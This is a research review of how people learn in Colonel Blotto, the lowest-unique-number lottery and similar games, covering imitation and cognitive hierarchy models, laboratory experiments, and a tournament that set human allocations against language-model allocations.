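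Copying winners can lead to equilibrium in this game because, in equilibrium, the chance that a number wins is proportional to how often people choose it. This follows because the chance that k is the winning number is npₖπₖ, and πₖ is the same for all numbers in equilibrium. A population that draws its choices from past winning numbers would therefore tend to stay in equilibrium, even if nobody had calculated it.

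Mohlin and colleagues prove that if imitation without a window settles on one pattern of play, that pattern is essentially the equilibrium. They also find that the average change in play follows the replicator dynamic multiplied by the expected number of players. Reinforcement learning follows the same dynamic without the multiplier, because each player learns only from their own result. Imitation is therefore about 27 times as fast in the laboratory and more than 50,000 times as fast in the lottery.

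Adding a window slightly changes where play settles. In simulations of the laboratory game, play settled very close to equilibrium with W = 3 and somewhat further away with W = 6.

### How well imitation fits the data

To compare the models, Mohlin and colleagues summed the squared differences between each number's predicted and actual share in every round, so a smaller total means a better fit. For the lottery, the best window was 1,999, which gave a total of 0.0044, compared with 0.0075 for fictitious play and 0.0107 for equilibrium. Fictitious play correctly predicted that people would move to higher numbers, but the predicted shift was too fast and included too few bets on very low numbers.

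Much of imitation's advantage comes from its starting point. Mohlin and colleagues set the initial attractions to match what people chose on the first day. When they started with equal attractions instead, the total rose to 0.0083, which is still better than equilibrium but worse than fictitious play, which started from the first-day choices.

The starting point matters even more in the laboratory. Over the first seven rounds, imitation scored 1.19 and equilibrium 1.52. Imitation scored 1.45 when it started from the equilibrium probabilities and 1.57 when it started from equal attractions. Over all 49 rounds, imitation and equilibrium were almost tied, at 8.76 and 8.79. Laboratory players came close to equilibrium so quickly that there was little learning to explain.

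Changes from one round to the next are more direct evidence that people imitated winners. When the winning number in the laboratory rose by ten, the average choice in the next round rose by about 1.5. In session-level data, past winning numbers accounted for 61% of the variation in changes in the average choice during the first 14 rounds, but only 9% during the last 14.

Mohlin and colleagues also inferred from the lottery bets how much credit each number had received. The credit was highest near the winning number and fell at about the same rate on both sides, which supports the triangular window. However, the inferred window was about 1,000, half the size of the best-fitting one.

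It is less clear whether players copied the exact winning number. By definition, only one player chose it, so it is likely to become more popular in the next round by chance alone. Mohlin and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated equilibrium play with no learning. Players also have a reason to avoid the exact number, since it loses if two of them copy it.

### Tests on three further games

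The rule was designed after the lottery data were known, which could explain its success there. To test it on new data, Mohlin and colleagues recruited players in Taipei for three other games with the numbers 1 to 100. They ran three sessions of 29 or 31 people, with 20 rounds of each game, and again showed them only the winning number and their own results.

In the first two games, only numbers chosen by exactly one player could win. The second-lowest of these won the first game, and the one closest to 50 won the second. The third game was a beauty contest, won by the choice closest to 0.3 times the median plus 5. In equilibrium, everyone chooses 7.

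The table shows how well each model fits 20 rounds of play, with smaller numbers again meaning a better fit. The first row is the original laboratory game, where the best window for the first 20 rounds was 5:

| Game | Imitation, W = 5 | Imitation, best window | Imitation, exact winner only | Reinforcement, best window | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest unique number | 4.08 | 4.08 | 12.99 | 6.90 | 4.37 |
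| Second-lowest | 2.74 | 2.71 | 8.07 | 5.25 | |
| Closest to 50 | 2.57 | 2.56 | 8.03 | 4.23 | 2.96 |
| Beauty contest | 31.16 | 5.54 | 5.54 | 28.41 | 9.23 |

In the two new games with unique numbers, the window from the original game worked almost as well as the best possible one. This is better evidence for the rule than its fit to the lottery. Reinforcement learning did worse in every game, even when it also credited nearby numbers. In any given game, at least nine people in each session never won a round, since there were only 20 rounds.

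In the beauty contest, the fixed window failed badly. By round 10, 95% of players had chosen 7, but a window of 5 gives the winning number only a fifth of the credit and spreads the rest over neighboring numbers. The rule did much better in the first five rounds, before most people had found the equilibrium, scoring 1.79 compared with 8.59 for equilibrium.

The game won by the unique number closest to 50 is the most relevant to Blotto because it shows what players treated as similar. If two unique numbers were equally close, the higher one won, so the numbers rank from best to worst as 50, 51, 49, 52, 48 and so on. The neighbors of 52 are 49 and 48 in this ranking, but 51 and 53 on the number line.

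In the first five rounds, players' choices followed the previous winner on the ranking but not on the number line. Players seem to have copied numbers that had a similar role in the game. Mohlin and colleagues then used the ranking for this game's fit statistics. That makes sense given the rules, but it means they chose the measure of similarity after seeing how people had played.

### Reasoning at first and learning later

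The imitation rule does not explain how people chose before anyone had won. In *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, Wang and Östling report that players in early rounds chose very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round numbers. They use a cognitive hierarchy model that allows for errors to explain the main differences from equilibrium.

The model can predict too many choices of very low and very high numbers. If level-0 players choose at random from all 99,999 numbers, most of their choices are far too high. The best response to them is 1, because no lower number can beat it. Level-1 players who make errors therefore cluster at the lowest numbers, and players at higher levels choose higher numbers to avoid them.

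Östling and colleagues estimated the average number of steps of reasoning, τ, separately for each week of the lottery. The table also shows how much of actual play each model matched, using weekly averages:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, τ | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Overlap with cognitive hierarchy | 63% | 73% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
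| Overlap with equilibrium | 49% | 61% | 67% | 67% | 70% | 76% | 76% |

The cognitive hierarchy fits better than equilibrium in every week, but it has two parameters that Östling and colleagues re-estimated each week, while equilibrium has none. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also estimated the number of players that would make equilibrium fit best, which gave about 22,000 in the first week and 42,000 in the last, both below the actual numbers. The cognitive hierarchy still fit better after this adjustment.

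An average of 1.8 steps in the first week is similar to what other experiments find. It is hard to believe that people later reasoned through six steps on average, since few players in simpler games go beyond two or three. The later estimates probably reflect learning. The two models complement each other because the cognitive hierarchy does not explain why τ rises and the imitation rule takes the first day's choices as given.

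Limited reasoning can also describe experienced players fairly well. When Östling and colleagues fixed τ at 1.5 for the laboratory game, the cognitive hierarchy model still fit the data better than equilibrium in six of the seven periods, including the last.

After the laboratory game, Östling and colleagues asked participants about their strategies and sorted the answers into four categories: choosing at random, sticking with one number, using a lucky number, and thinking about what others would do. Copying past winners was not a category, so the classification does not directly support the imitation rule.

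### What counts as a similar allocation

The published version, *Learning by similarity-weighted imitation in winner-takes-all games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2020), presents the rule as a model for games with large, ordered strategy sets and a salient winner. Blotto has a large strategy set, and a Blotto tournament can have a salient winner, but allocations have no natural order.

One could measure how similar two allocations are by counting the troops a player would have to move to turn one into the other. By this measure, 30-30-30-30-0-0 and 31-31-31-25-1-1 are only five troops apart, yet the second beats the first by five fields to one. And 0-0-30-30-30-30 is 60 troops away from 30-30-30-30-0-0, although both follow the same idea of splitting the troops evenly over four fields and leaving two empty.

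The two games also differ in how many neighbors a strategy has. A number in Limbo has at most ten others within a distance of five. The equal split in Blotto has 11,252 other allocations within five troops, but that is only about one in 21,000 of all allocations. A small window would therefore spread what players learn over a tiny part of the game, and a large one would combine allocations that perform very differently.

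Players might instead judge similarity by features, such as how many fields an allocation reinforces or which last digits it uses. This would fit Arad and Rubinstein's theory, and the game with numbers closest to 50 shows that people can use something other than numerical distance when the rules make another comparison useful. In *Feature-weighted categorized play across symmetric games*, Mühlenbernd and LiCalzi found that a learning model based on features fit much better than standard ones. But their model concerns similarity between games, so it does not show which allocations people would group together.

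A modeler would also have to decide whom players imitate. In Limbo only one person wins the main prize, so it makes no difference whether players copy only the winner or copy everyone in proportion to their earnings. In Blotto it makes an enormous difference. Mohlin and colleagues describe several versions of imitation, which would give these credits to two of the allocations from the 2012 student tournament:

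| What players imitate | Equal split | 2-31-31-31-23-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best allocation | 0 | 3.83 |
| Every allocation, by its score | 2.33 | 3.83 |
| Every allocation, by its score times its number of users | about 1,220 | 3.83 |

About 525 students used the equal split and only one used the winning allocation. If players copied everyone, the equal split would get more than 300 times as much credit as the winning allocation, but if they copied only the winner, the equal split would get none.

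Imitators may also be easier to exploit in Blotto than in Limbo. In *Learning by Imitation in Games*, an earlier version of the paper, Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2014) note that opponents can easily exploit imitators in games like rock-paper-scissors, but they think this is difficult in Limbo because it has so many numbers and payoffs. In Blotto, if everyone copied 2-31-31-31-23-2, a player could give up one of the fields with 31 troops and win the other five.

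Experimenters could find out which kind of similarity people use by telling them only the winning allocation after each round. Suppose 2-31-31-31-23-2 wins. If players judge similarity by the number of troops moved, allocations like 3-30-31-31-23-2 should become more common, but 31-2-2-31-23-31 should not. If they judge it by features and ignore the order of the fields, 31-2-2-31-23-31 should become more common too.

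## How laboratory players change their allocations with practice

In the main repeated Blotto experiments, players see their opponent's whole allocation next to their own after each round, so they can copy it, respond to it, or work out what a different allocation would have won. But they play only 15 to 45 rounds under one set of rules, whereas the simulated players of Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski had 50 million. These experiments can therefore show how people begin to adjust, but not how they would play after many more rounds.

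### Unequal budgets and repeated amounts

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2009), 128 students at Purdue University divided tokens over eight fields. One player in each pair had 200 tokens and the other had 120, and each earned money for every field they won. The students played 15 rounds under the usual rule, in which whoever puts more tokens on a field wins it. In another 15 rounds, a lottery decided each field, and a player's chance of winning was their share of the tokens on it. Half the students faced a randomly chosen opponent each round, and the other half kept the same opponent throughout.

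In equilibrium under the usual rule, the stronger player puts between 0 and 50 tokens on each field, with every amount equally likely. The weaker player leaves a field empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise does the same. The stronger player therefore wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the fields.

The stronger players in the experiment won 71%. Only 0.5% of all amounts were above 50, and the weaker players often left fields empty, as predicted. Chowdhury and colleagues were impressed that people who had never seen the game behaved like this within an hour.

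The match in winnings is weaker evidence of equilibrium play than it looks, because the weaker players could have been far from equilibrium and still have earned almost exactly what it predicts. As in the game with equal budgets, almost any allocation does equally well against uniform amounts. Any division of 120 tokens with no more than 50 on a field wins an average of 120/50 = 2.4 of the eight fields, or 30%. The amounts players chose fit the equilibrium less well than their winnings did, because both kinds of player chose very low and moderately high amounts too often.

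When opponents changed every round, the stronger students put exactly the same amount on a field as in the previous round about 50% of the time, and the weaker students about 35% of the time. With a fixed opponent, both groups did so about 20% of the time.

A regression shows the same difference. It estimates how many extra tokens a player puts on a field for each extra token they put there in the previous round:

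| | Changing opponents | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Weaker player | 0.15 | 0.01 |

When opponents changed, players carried over slightly more of their allocation to a field if they had won it (another 0.05 for the stronger players and 0.07 for the weaker ones). Chowdhury and colleagues call this the "hot box" effect, after the boxes that represented the fields on screen. The effect disappeared when the opponent stayed the same.

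Equilibrium play against a fixed opponent requires drawing a new random allocation each round, because the opponent can exploit a pattern. Repetition is much less of a mistake when opponents change and can't recognize each other, since the players as a group can still be following a mixed strategy. Consistent with this, players who varied their amounts from round to round won more fields against a fixed opponent, but not significantly more against changing ones. The students therefore seem to have been more unpredictable against a fixed opponent, where it mattered, although even there the stronger players carried over some of their previous amounts.

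The reason players repeated themselves is less clear. The regression allows for differences between players' average amounts, but the budget gives everyone in the same role the same average. The regression therefore can't distinguish a lasting preference for certain fields from a reaction to the last result.

In the deterministic game with a fixed opponent, students put about three more tokens on each of the four fields on the left than on each of those on the right, and this preference did not fade significantly over the 15 rounds. The main change over time was that stronger players who faced changing opponents won fewer fields in later rounds.

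Avrahami and Kareev (2009) also gave players unequal budgets, in an experiment with 144 participants. They opened only one field for each player and compared the two amounts. A player with the smaller budget should give up some fields to match the stronger player on the rest, and the participants' allocations did respond to the difference in budgets. In *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions* (2014), Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues added fields that differed in how likely they were to count, and players tended to put more on the ones more likely to count. Both findings describe average behavior, which people could produce from the first round without learning anything.

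### Forty-five rounds against the same opponent

In the longest of these experiments, *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues (2015) had 148 students at the University of Nottingham play 45 rounds against a fixed opponent, with 120 tokens each. Some fields were worth more points than others, and whoever won more points in a round received 50 pence.

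The first of the three games had three fields worth one point each. The second had one large field worth two points and three small ones worth one each. The third had one large field worth three points and four small ones worth one each. In the second and third games, a player could win by taking the large field and any small one, or by taking all the small ones.

Montero and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically. Players should put more on the large field than its share of the points, and they should rarely bet everything on a set of fields that is only just enough to win. The table calls such a bet a bare-majority allocation. For the game with three equal fields, the "large" field is the one at the top of the list:

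| Field values | Budget on large field, equilibrium | All rounds | Last 15 rounds | Bare-majority allocations, equilibrium | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 35% | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 42% | 42% | 6% | 32% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 58% | 49% | 47% | 8% | 31% |

The most common choice in the three-field game was 60-60-0, in some order. It is a bare-majority allocation, and 61-58-1 beats it two times out of three if the player using 61-58-1 doesn't know which field the opponent will leave empty.

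Students learned to spread their tokens more widely. In all three games, allocations that covered more fields than necessary became more common over time. In the two games with a large field, the share of allocations that covered every field rose to near the equilibrium values of 76% and 64%.

The students did not learn to put enough on the large field. In the five-field game, the amount they put there fell during the early rounds, moving further from equilibrium. This makes sense if they were learning from their results, because they could see the benefit of putting one token on a field that the opponent often left empty. Moving towards equilibrium does not necessarily help against opponents who are themselves out of equilibrium, and students who put more on the large field did not win significantly more often. In the four-field game, they won slightly less often.

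Students were good at being unpredictable. Their allocations to the large field were essentially unrelated from one round to the next, and there was no hot-box effect. Students who changed their allocations more between rounds won more often in all three games.

Some players were still much better than others. If every round were a coin toss, the two players in a pair would differ by 5.4 wins on average after 45 rounds. The actual average was 6.8, and one student beat their opponent 34 rounds to 11.

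Montero and colleagues also measured how far play was from equilibrium by finding the single allocation that would have won most often against everyone's choices. No allocation can win more than half the time against an equilibrium strategy:

| Field values | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 71% | 70% | 67% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 68% | 65% | 68% |

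Part of the excess over 50% comes from picking the best allocation after seeing the choices. Each block contains roughly 700 to 800 choices, so the standard error of a win rate is a little under two percentage points. Under equilibrium play, even an allocation whose measured win rate was five standard errors too high would show only about 59%. So the students were beatable, and 45 rounds of practice changed this very little.

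The students were no easier to beat in the more complicated games, and they were less exploitable than a player who always divided the budget over a bare majority in proportion to the fields' values. The best reply would beat such a player 67% of the time with three fields, 75% with four and 80% with five.

### Games in which players don't need to randomize

In the usual version of Blotto, people might miss equilibrium because they randomize badly or because they haven't learned which amounts work well. Under the lottery rule, a player with x tokens on a field wins it with probability x/(x + y) against an opponent with y tokens. This rule helps to separate the two explanations because its equilibrium is one fixed allocation, so players don't need to randomize. In that equilibrium, players who want to win as much total value as possible divide their budgets in proportion to the fields' values.

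In the lottery rounds at Purdue, an even split meant 25 tokens on each field for the stronger player and 15 for the weaker one. Average allocations were close to these amounts, but individual choices varied widely throughout the 15 rounds. Students who divided their tokens less evenly earned less.

In *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, Duffy and Matros (2017) used the lottery rule with four fields of different values. They recruited 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh, gave each student 120 tokens per round, and re-paired them every round within groups of six. Each student played 20 rounds in which they earned the total value of the fields they won, and 20 rounds in which whoever won more than half the total value took the whole prize.

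The majority rule changes the equilibrium because a field then matters only if winning it can turn an overall loss into a win. With values of 35, 30, 25 and 10, any two of the first three fields make a majority and the last field can never affect the result, so players should put 40 tokens on each of the first three and none on the last. With values of 45, 25, 20 and 10, a player needs either the first field and any other, or all of the last three. The first field is decisive three times as often as each of the others, so it should get 60 tokens and the others 20 each.

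These are the students' average allocations, rounded to whole tokens:

| Field values | Rule | Equilibrium | All 20 rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Total value | 42-36-30-12 | 45-40-28-8 | 45-39-28-8 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40-40-40-0 | 35-45-36-4 | 33-46-36-3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Total value | 54-30-24-12 | 60-32-19-9 | 61-31-19-9 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60-20-20-20 | 59-23-19-19 | 57-23-21-20 |

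The averages are close to equilibrium, and most of them moved in the predicted direction when the rule changed. For example, the field worth 10 received far fewer tokens when it could never affect the outcome. But the closest match in the table may be partly luck, because students put about 60 tokens on the field worth 45 under both rules, and this is the equilibrium amount under the majority rule.

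Practice made little difference. In the majority game with a worthless last field, students put tokens on that field 57% of the time overall and 54% of the time in the last five rounds. The right amount is always zero, so a failure to randomize can't explain this mistake.

Duffy and Matros found some movement towards equilibrium. They compared the first and last five rounds for each of the 16 combinations of field and rule, and in 14 of them at least half of the 12 groups moved closer. If groups moved closer or further away by chance, this would happen in about ten of the 16. Groups with unusual averages at first would also tend to have less unusual ones later, even without learning. Individual players' allocations did not move significantly closer to equilibrium under the majority rule, and under the total-value rule there is only weak evidence that they did so for one of the two sets of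 values.

### How little the mistakes cost

A short calculation shows why improvement might be slow. Under the total-value rule, one more token on field j adds about vⱼyⱼ/(xⱼ + yⱼ)² to a player's expected score, where vⱼ is the field's value. If the best response uses every field, this gain must be the same on all of them, since otherwise the player should move a token. With budgets X and Y, this gives

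xⱼ = (X + Y) × √(vⱼyⱼ) / Σₖ √(vₖyₖ) − yⱼ.

The best response to the students' average allocation of 60-32-19-9 is 54-30-24-12 to the nearest token, which is also the equilibrium. Duffy and Matros report that equilibrium was the best response to average play in their other three games as well.

But playing the equilibrium against that average wins only 50.3 points out of 100, compared with 50 for playing the average itself. At 20 cents a point, the gain is worth about six cents in a round that counts for payment. The lottery also makes a player's score vary by about 28 points from round to round, so a player who compared average scores would need almost 10,000 rounds before the standard error was as small as the gain. Individual students were often further from equilibrium than the average, so they had more to gain, but they had only 20 rounds to find out.

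### Fields that stand out

In *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues (2021) used the lottery rule to test whether a noticeable field attracts too many tokens. Students at Chapman University played 20 rounds against changing opponents. In the main games, each player had 200 tokens to divide among four fields. All four fields were identical in one game. In the others, one field had a black circle instead of a white one, or was worth slightly more or less than the rest. The order of the fields changed at random, so a preference for one side of the screen couldn't explain the results.

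There were 32 students in each game. The table shows the average share of the budget that they put on the distinctive field, or on an arbitrary one if all four were identical:

| Game | Equilibrium | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical fields | 25% | 25.7% | 25.6% |
| One field with a black circle | 25% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| One field worth 16.5, the others 14.5 | 27.5% | 31.6% | 31.7% |
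| One field worth 13.5, the others 15.5 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 19.1% |

Students overreacted to differences in value and kept doing so with practice. The black circle had a smaller effect, which may have been fading. In the last ten rounds the excess was 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be chance.

In all three games with a distinctive field, the amount an individual student put on that field varied significantly less from round to round in the second half. Where the field values differed, students were settling around the wrong amount, which is a failure to learn rather than a failure to randomize.

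Putting 31% of the budget on the more valuable field is also difficult to explain as a response to what others do. If the opponent puts 31.7% there and divides the rest equally, the best response is about 27.4%, slightly less than in equilibrium. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, a player would have to expect the opponent to put more than 82% on that field to justify putting 31% on it. Players put that much there in fewer than one allocation in 200.

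Mistakes again cost players little. In the games with equal budgets, a student who had best responded to the opponent's actual allocation would have gained about 0.7 points on an expected 30, worth three or four cents in each of the five rounds that counted for payment. Such small losses can explain why people didn't correct their choices, but not why those choices leaned towards the more valuable field in the first place.

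### Clearer feedback in a simpler contest

Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, tested whether removing noise from the results helps players learn in a contest with only one number to choose. Two players each have eight points and decide how many to invest in winning a prize of another eight. A player's chance of winning is their share of the total investment, and they keep whatever they don't invest. In equilibrium, both invest two points. Investing more than two earns less on average than investing two, no matter what the opponent does.

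The experiment tried to remove two sources of noise. First, players in some groups received shares of the prize in proportion to their investments, so luck did not affect the split. Second, during the middle 20 of the 40 rounds, players could see what each of their other options would have earned in that round (their forgone payoffs).

In the first study, 144 participants played against changing opponents. In the last ten rounds, when forgone payoffs were again hidden, players who divided the prize invested 1.99 points on average, and both players invested two points in 88% of pairs. In the ordinary lottery contest, the average was 3.28 points, and both players invested two points in 3% of pairs.

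A second study, with 142 participants online, used amounts from 0 to 80 and included groups that never saw forgone payoffs. The equilibrium investment was 20. These are the averages for the last ten rounds:

| | Saw forgone payoffs earlier | Never saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Players divided the prize | 19.9 | 27.4 |
| A lottery decided the prize | 40.1 | 28.9 |

Average choices matched equilibrium only when the players divided the prize and had seen their forgone payoffs. In the lottery contest, forgone payoffs depend on a random draw, which can make a bad choice look good. Seeing them did not help there and may have made choices worse, although the difference between 40.1 and 28.9 is not statistically significant.

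All the players knew the rules and saw their opponent's choice, so those who divided the prize could have calculated their forgone payoffs, but most apparently didn't. Masiliūnas modelled the first study's data by combining reinforcement learning (learning from payoffs), learning from beliefs about opponents, and preferences such as risk aversion. The model fits well mainly because of its version of reinforcement learning, which also includes payoffs that players saw but didn't receive.

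Forgone payoffs are much harder to use in Blotto. An experimenter can show players what eight other investments would have earned, but not what millions of other allocations would have won. Opponents also have a reason to keep changing what they play, so an allocation that wins in one round can lose in the next, even though the usual rule doesn't use a lottery to pick the winner.

The three-field game at Nottingham shows how little a player can learn from wins and losses alone. A student who happened to find the allocation that wins 66% of the time would have to play it almost 40 times before the difference from 50% reached two standard errors, and an opponent who faced them every round would notice long before that. The possible advantage also shrinks as opponents get closer to equilibrium.

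### Whether reasoning by features explains the remaining errors

Montero and colleagues see signs of reasoning by features in the popular choices at Nottingham. In the three-field game, the natural starting point is 40-40-40. Concentrating on two fields gives 60-60-0, and a further step gives 61-58-1, which uses a single token to win a field the opponent left empty. Players took an average of 7.7, 8.6 and 12.7 seconds to choose these allocations, the order this account predicts. Amounts ending in 0 also became less common over the 45 rounds in all three games.

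Response times in the five-field game fit less well with the idea that more steps of reasoning take longer. Montero and colleagues suggest that 100-5-5-5-5 takes more steps than the equal split, because it beats several popular bare-majority allocations. But students took an average of 10.1 seconds to choose it, compared with 13.1 seconds for the equal split. This is weak evidence either way, because 100-5-5-5-5 was chosen only about 40 times, and one student could have made nearly all of those choices.

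A more basic difficulty is that players may choose 60-60-0 simply because two fields are enough to win. In the first round, 15 of 46 students chose it. They could have been responding to an expected equal split, but many of the people who explained their Blotto choices to a teammate just wanted to win a majority. Learning could also produce the later changes without further steps of reasoning. A student who loses a field by 60 to 61 has a reason to stop using round numbers, and one who loses an empty field to a single token has a reason to stop leaving fields empty. Montero and colleagues themselves warn that reasoning in steps is a more natural explanation for a first play than for 45 rounds.

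The experiment with distinctive fields is even harder to reconcile with steps of reasoning. A player who expects others to put too much on the more valuable field should put slightly less than the equilibrium amount there, but students put more. They behaved more like people at the starting point than people who had reasoned beyond it. Duffy and Matros found a pattern that fits steps of reasoning better. When three fields mattered equally under the majority rule, students put the most on the one worth 30, perhaps because they expected opponents either to concentrate on the one worth 35 or to neglect it because they, too, expected others to concentrate there.

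With practice, the Nottingham students covered more fields and used fewer round numbers. These are two of the features that Arad and Rubinstein identified in first plays, so features are a plausible description of what people adjust. But the theory describes how people choose an allocation and has no rule for how a result in one round changes a feature in the next, so it can't explain why some errors disappear and others persist. Small losses, noisy results and people's attraction to certain fields and numbers explain the persistent errors at least as well.

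Testing these explanations against each other would require fitting learning rules to the choices, as Mohlin and colleagues did for the Swedish lottery. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta; Montero and colleagues; and Duffy and Matros all use regressions to follow choices over time, but none estimates a learning rule. Their data could be used to compare learning about individual fields with learning about features. If players learn about individual fields, someone who leaves field 3 empty and loses it to a single token should start to put tokens there. If they learn about features, that player should become less likely to leave any field empty, including fields they have never lost this way.

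## Evidence from online games, a public tournament and election campaigns

Someone who best responds to what they expect of their opponents should change their allocation when their opponents change, while someone who follows a fixed rule, such as concentrating on just enough fields to win, should keep the same one.

The prediction holds only if players expect the new opponents to play differently enough to change the best response. Otherwise even a perfect best responder would keep the same allocation.

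### One game against three groups of opponents

Dagaev and colleagues tested this most directly. In autumn 2025 they recruited 222 people through YouTube and social media for three tournaments of their election game, with 100 campaign trips, nine states and majority scoring. In the first tournament, people played only each other. The second added one allocation from each of several language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The third had equal numbers of allocations from people and models. After invalid entries were removed, there were 205 human allocations in the first tournament and 207 in each of the others.

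Entrants submitted all three allocations on one form, which listed their opponents but didn't describe how the models played. They saw no results between tournaments, so any change in their allocations would have to come from reasoning about the opponents, not from learning.

The table shows how many states people treated as strong, meaning that they gave them more than 11 trips. The "step" is the number of steps of reasoning that Dagaev and colleagues assign to each group:

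| Strong states | Step | People, first tournament | People, second | People, third | Models, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.4% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 2 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 11.2% | 11.1% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 54.6% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5+ | 12.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 4.8% |
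| 3 | 5+ | 7.8% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 5+ | 1.5% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 5.3% |

Dagaev and colleagues list no allocations without a strong state, but the other groups don't add up to 100%. The remainder must belong in the first row, because nine strong states would take at least 108 trips.

People's last digits hardly changed either:

| Last digit | People, first tournament | People, second | People, third | Models, second | Models, third |
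|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 30.0% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 18.3% | 18.5% | 36.7% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 12.3% | 12.6% | 21.7% | 18.0% |
| 3–9 | 38.2% | 39.5% | 38.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Individuals may have changed more than these group totals show. The number of people with five strong states fell from 112 to 100, but many more than 12 people could have switched, some in each direction. Dagaev and colleagues don't report how many entrants changed their allocation, although the form included a question about this. They do note that some allocations recur near the top of the rankings. Four finished in the top ten all three times, so at least a few successful entrants almost certainly submitted the same nine numbers each time.

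### How the language models played

More than half of the models' allocations in the third tournament had at most one strong state, compared with 9% of people's. The simplest such allocation is 11 trips to each of the nine states, which leaves one trip unused. An opponent who does the same but adds the last trip to one state wins that state and ties the other eight, and so wins by five votes to four.

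Equal splitting also explains many of the 1s in the models' last digits, because a ninth of the budget, rounded down, is 11. In Arad and Rubinstein's game, by contrast, a 1 often means that a player has added one troop to a round number to beat it.

People won an average of 4.52 states per match in the second tournament, and models won 4.36. In the third, people averaged 4.63 and models 4.37. The difference is clearer in tournament points, where a win is worth one point and a tie half a point. Judging from the results for individual models in the third tournament, models averaged 175 of a possible 413 points and people averaged 238. People took all the top ten places in both tournaments.

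However, the four best models did better than the average person. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 averaged 291, GPT-5 averaged 277 and o3 averaged 268. At the low end, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would play. The results also depend on the prompt, which called for an allocation and a justification and gave the models no feedback.

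### Whether people had a reason to change

In the second tournament, the models' percentages correspond to 23 allocations, only a tenth of all entries, so even someone who knew exactly how the models would play had little to gain from responding to them.

The third tournament is a better test, but many people still had no need to change, because an allocation with at least 12 trips in each of five states already beats 11 trips in every state. The four allocations that were always in the top ten won 72% to 81% of the available points against people alone, and 83% to 85% in the third tournament, where half the opponents were models.

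People who concentrated on fewer than five states had more reason to change, because an allocation with four strong states usually loses to an equal split. Yet the share of people with two, three or four strong states rose from 21% in the first tournament to 27% in the third. These people either didn't expect the models to split equally or didn't act on that expectation.

Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their choices mainly on the rules of the game and treated the models much like human opponents. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if people thought about their opponents and expected the models to play like humans. Some entrants may not have wanted to work out three different allocations for a chance to win a signed book. A stronger test would show entrants how the new opponents had played before, or ask entrants how they expected those opponents to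 play, and then track each person's choices.

### Whether giving up four states takes four steps

Four steps are more than people usually take in simpler games. Counting each abandoned state as a step also gives an implausible distribution of levels. If the levels followed the Poisson distribution of the cognitive hierarchy model, the ratio of level 1 to level 0 players would imply an average of 0.3 steps, but the ratio of level 4 to level 3 players would imply 19.5.

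The level-0 group also contains a mixture of strategies. In the second tournament, people with exactly one strong state won 3.18 states per match, while models in the same group won 4.40. Near-equal splits should do about equally well no matter who submits them, so some of these people must have divided their trips quite differently. For example, putting all 100 trips into one state also produces exactly one strong state.

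Under majority scoring, concentrating on five states, as in 20-20-20-20-20-0-0-0-0, is already a best response to level 0, so the chain doesn't need four steps. The same allocation also beats opponents who divide their trips as evenly as possible over eight, seven or six states. A player who chooses it could have been responding to any of these opponents.

The player may instead have simply wanted to win a majority, like many of the students who explained their Blotto choices to a teammate. We can't tell from the number of strong states whether the player followed this rule, reasoned one step or reasoned four steps.

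The amounts on the weak states are more informative. Allocations with at least one trip in every state took 28 of the 30 places in the three top tens. The allocation that won the first two tournaments, 4-13-3-17-21-3-21-5-13, put three to five trips on each of its weak states. This makes sense if a player expects others to leave those states empty or nearly empty, but it could also be a precaution.

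### Winning states and winning matches

The best number of strong states depends on whether success means winning states or winning matches. These are the average numbers of states that people won per match:

| Strong states | First tournament | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.36 | 4.63 | 5.62 |
| 7 | 4.47 | 4.72 | 5.58 |
| 6 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 4.54 |
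| 3 | 4.13 | 4.01 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 3.68 | 2.82 |

By this measure, allocations with four strong states did best in the first tournament and those with eight did best in the third, although only three people chose eight. But entrants were competing to win matches, and allocations with exactly five strong states took 29 of the 30 top-ten places.

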